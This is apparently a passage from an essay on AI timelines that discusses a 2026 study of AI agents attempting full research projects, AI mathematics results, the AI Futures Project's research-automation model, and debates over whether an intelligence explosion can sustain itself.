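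Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on entire research projects. The team included Steve Newman, whose forecast depends on several missing breakthroughs. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data an AI model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own AI use, further credits for computer chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

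The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

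Both also finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts and never received an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the faults were serious enough that these biases probably didn't change the outcome. A field with many more of these agents would complete many more experiments, but it might drop a promising idea as quickly as they did.

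A more serious limitation is that the models soon became outdated, and newer ones might do much better on the same research questions. On Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the time.

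### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Mathematics results from the same autumn seem to support the opposite view. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected n². The work included a faster method and a proof that no method could do better. Systems that can produce such results are clearly capable of original ideas.

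Finding a new way to build AI differs from these problems in two respects. The first is the cost of checking an answer. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so an AI system can try many wrong proofs before it finds a right one. Suppose one idea in a thousand is right. The search will cost about $1,000 if each test costs $1, but about $1 billion if each test is a training run that costs $1 million. Small training runs are cheaper but less reliable tests.

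The other difference is that mathematicians had already stated the question exactly, while nobody has stated as exactly what AI lacks. Forecasters who think the missing idea is continual learning can at least design a test for it. Those who expect a completely new kind of system can't yet say what would count as partial success, so it's hard to reward an AI system for getting closer.

Much of AI research is easier to check, and that part may matter more than the exceptions. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems are already good at that kind of work, so their labour counts for a lot if a forecaster is extending trends. But if AGI depends on another idea like the transformer, as other forecasters think, then even by Anthropic's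 account the decisive step may be a different kind of work.

AI systems might also learn good research judgement the way they learned other skills. Anthropic notes that earlier models couldn't explain why a joke was funny, and later ones could. Results in mathematics give this some support. METR found that progress on mathematics tests hadn't sped up much at Anthropic, even while AI systems were solving famous problems, so ordinary tests may be slow to show improvement in the ability to make discoveries.

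Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that larger versions of current models will never match a great researcher's judgement, and that progress would then need something like a replacement for the transformer. In that case, people would have to find the replacement before AI systems could supply that judgement themselves. The systems could still shorten the wait by testing people's ideas faster.

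### How the AI Futures model turns AI labour into a date

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its current model treats AI labour as part of a loop. AI systems add to human coding work, which lets a company run more experiments, although doubling the coding doesn't double the experiments because compute also limits them. How much the company learns from the experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which AI systems can also improve. The results make AI software more efficient, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute produce more capable AI systems, which then do more of the coding and choose better experiments.

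The model therefore includes most of the complications that a simple count of AI researchers leaves out. But it describes progress as continuous, with no separate step at which the loop stops until somebody has a new idea. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires such an idea would have to add the wait for it.

Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with eight inputs. In February 2026 it predicted that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had a much faster timetable, in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers around March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year.

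Recent evidence fits the faster timetable better than many people expected. METR has already found the doubled pace of progress that *AI 2027* doesn't predict until early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of the scenario. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's own figures for AI's share of its research. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. But his projection relies on less than a year of rapid growth, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

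The dates also depend on whether the loop can sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued in September 2026 that the loop's effect would have to be five to ten times as strong for that to happen. For example, if a 10 percent improvement in AI led to a further improvement of 2 percent, then another of 0.4 percent, and so on, the total would level off at 12.5 percent. If the effect were five times as strong, each improvement would lead to another just as large, and progress would continue without any extra people or compute.

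MacAskill and Moorhouse were more optimistic. They cited estimates that doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of software. If so, each improvement would lead to a larger one. But the estimates come from four narrow areas of computing, and the two for machine learning cover only ten years and four years. METR's finding doesn't settle the question, because a company can double its pace with AI's help while still relying on a growing supply of compute.

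METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration at Anthropic within 12 months, though it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it learned more. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by some of Kirgis's colleagues, points out that a bottleneck can be hard to recognise before it starts to slow progress. A missing idea could be such a bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, research would be 100 times as fast if AI systems did 99 percent of today's research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. But today's tasks mostly improve today's methods, and the search for new methods to replace them could make up much more than 1 percent of the work still to be done.
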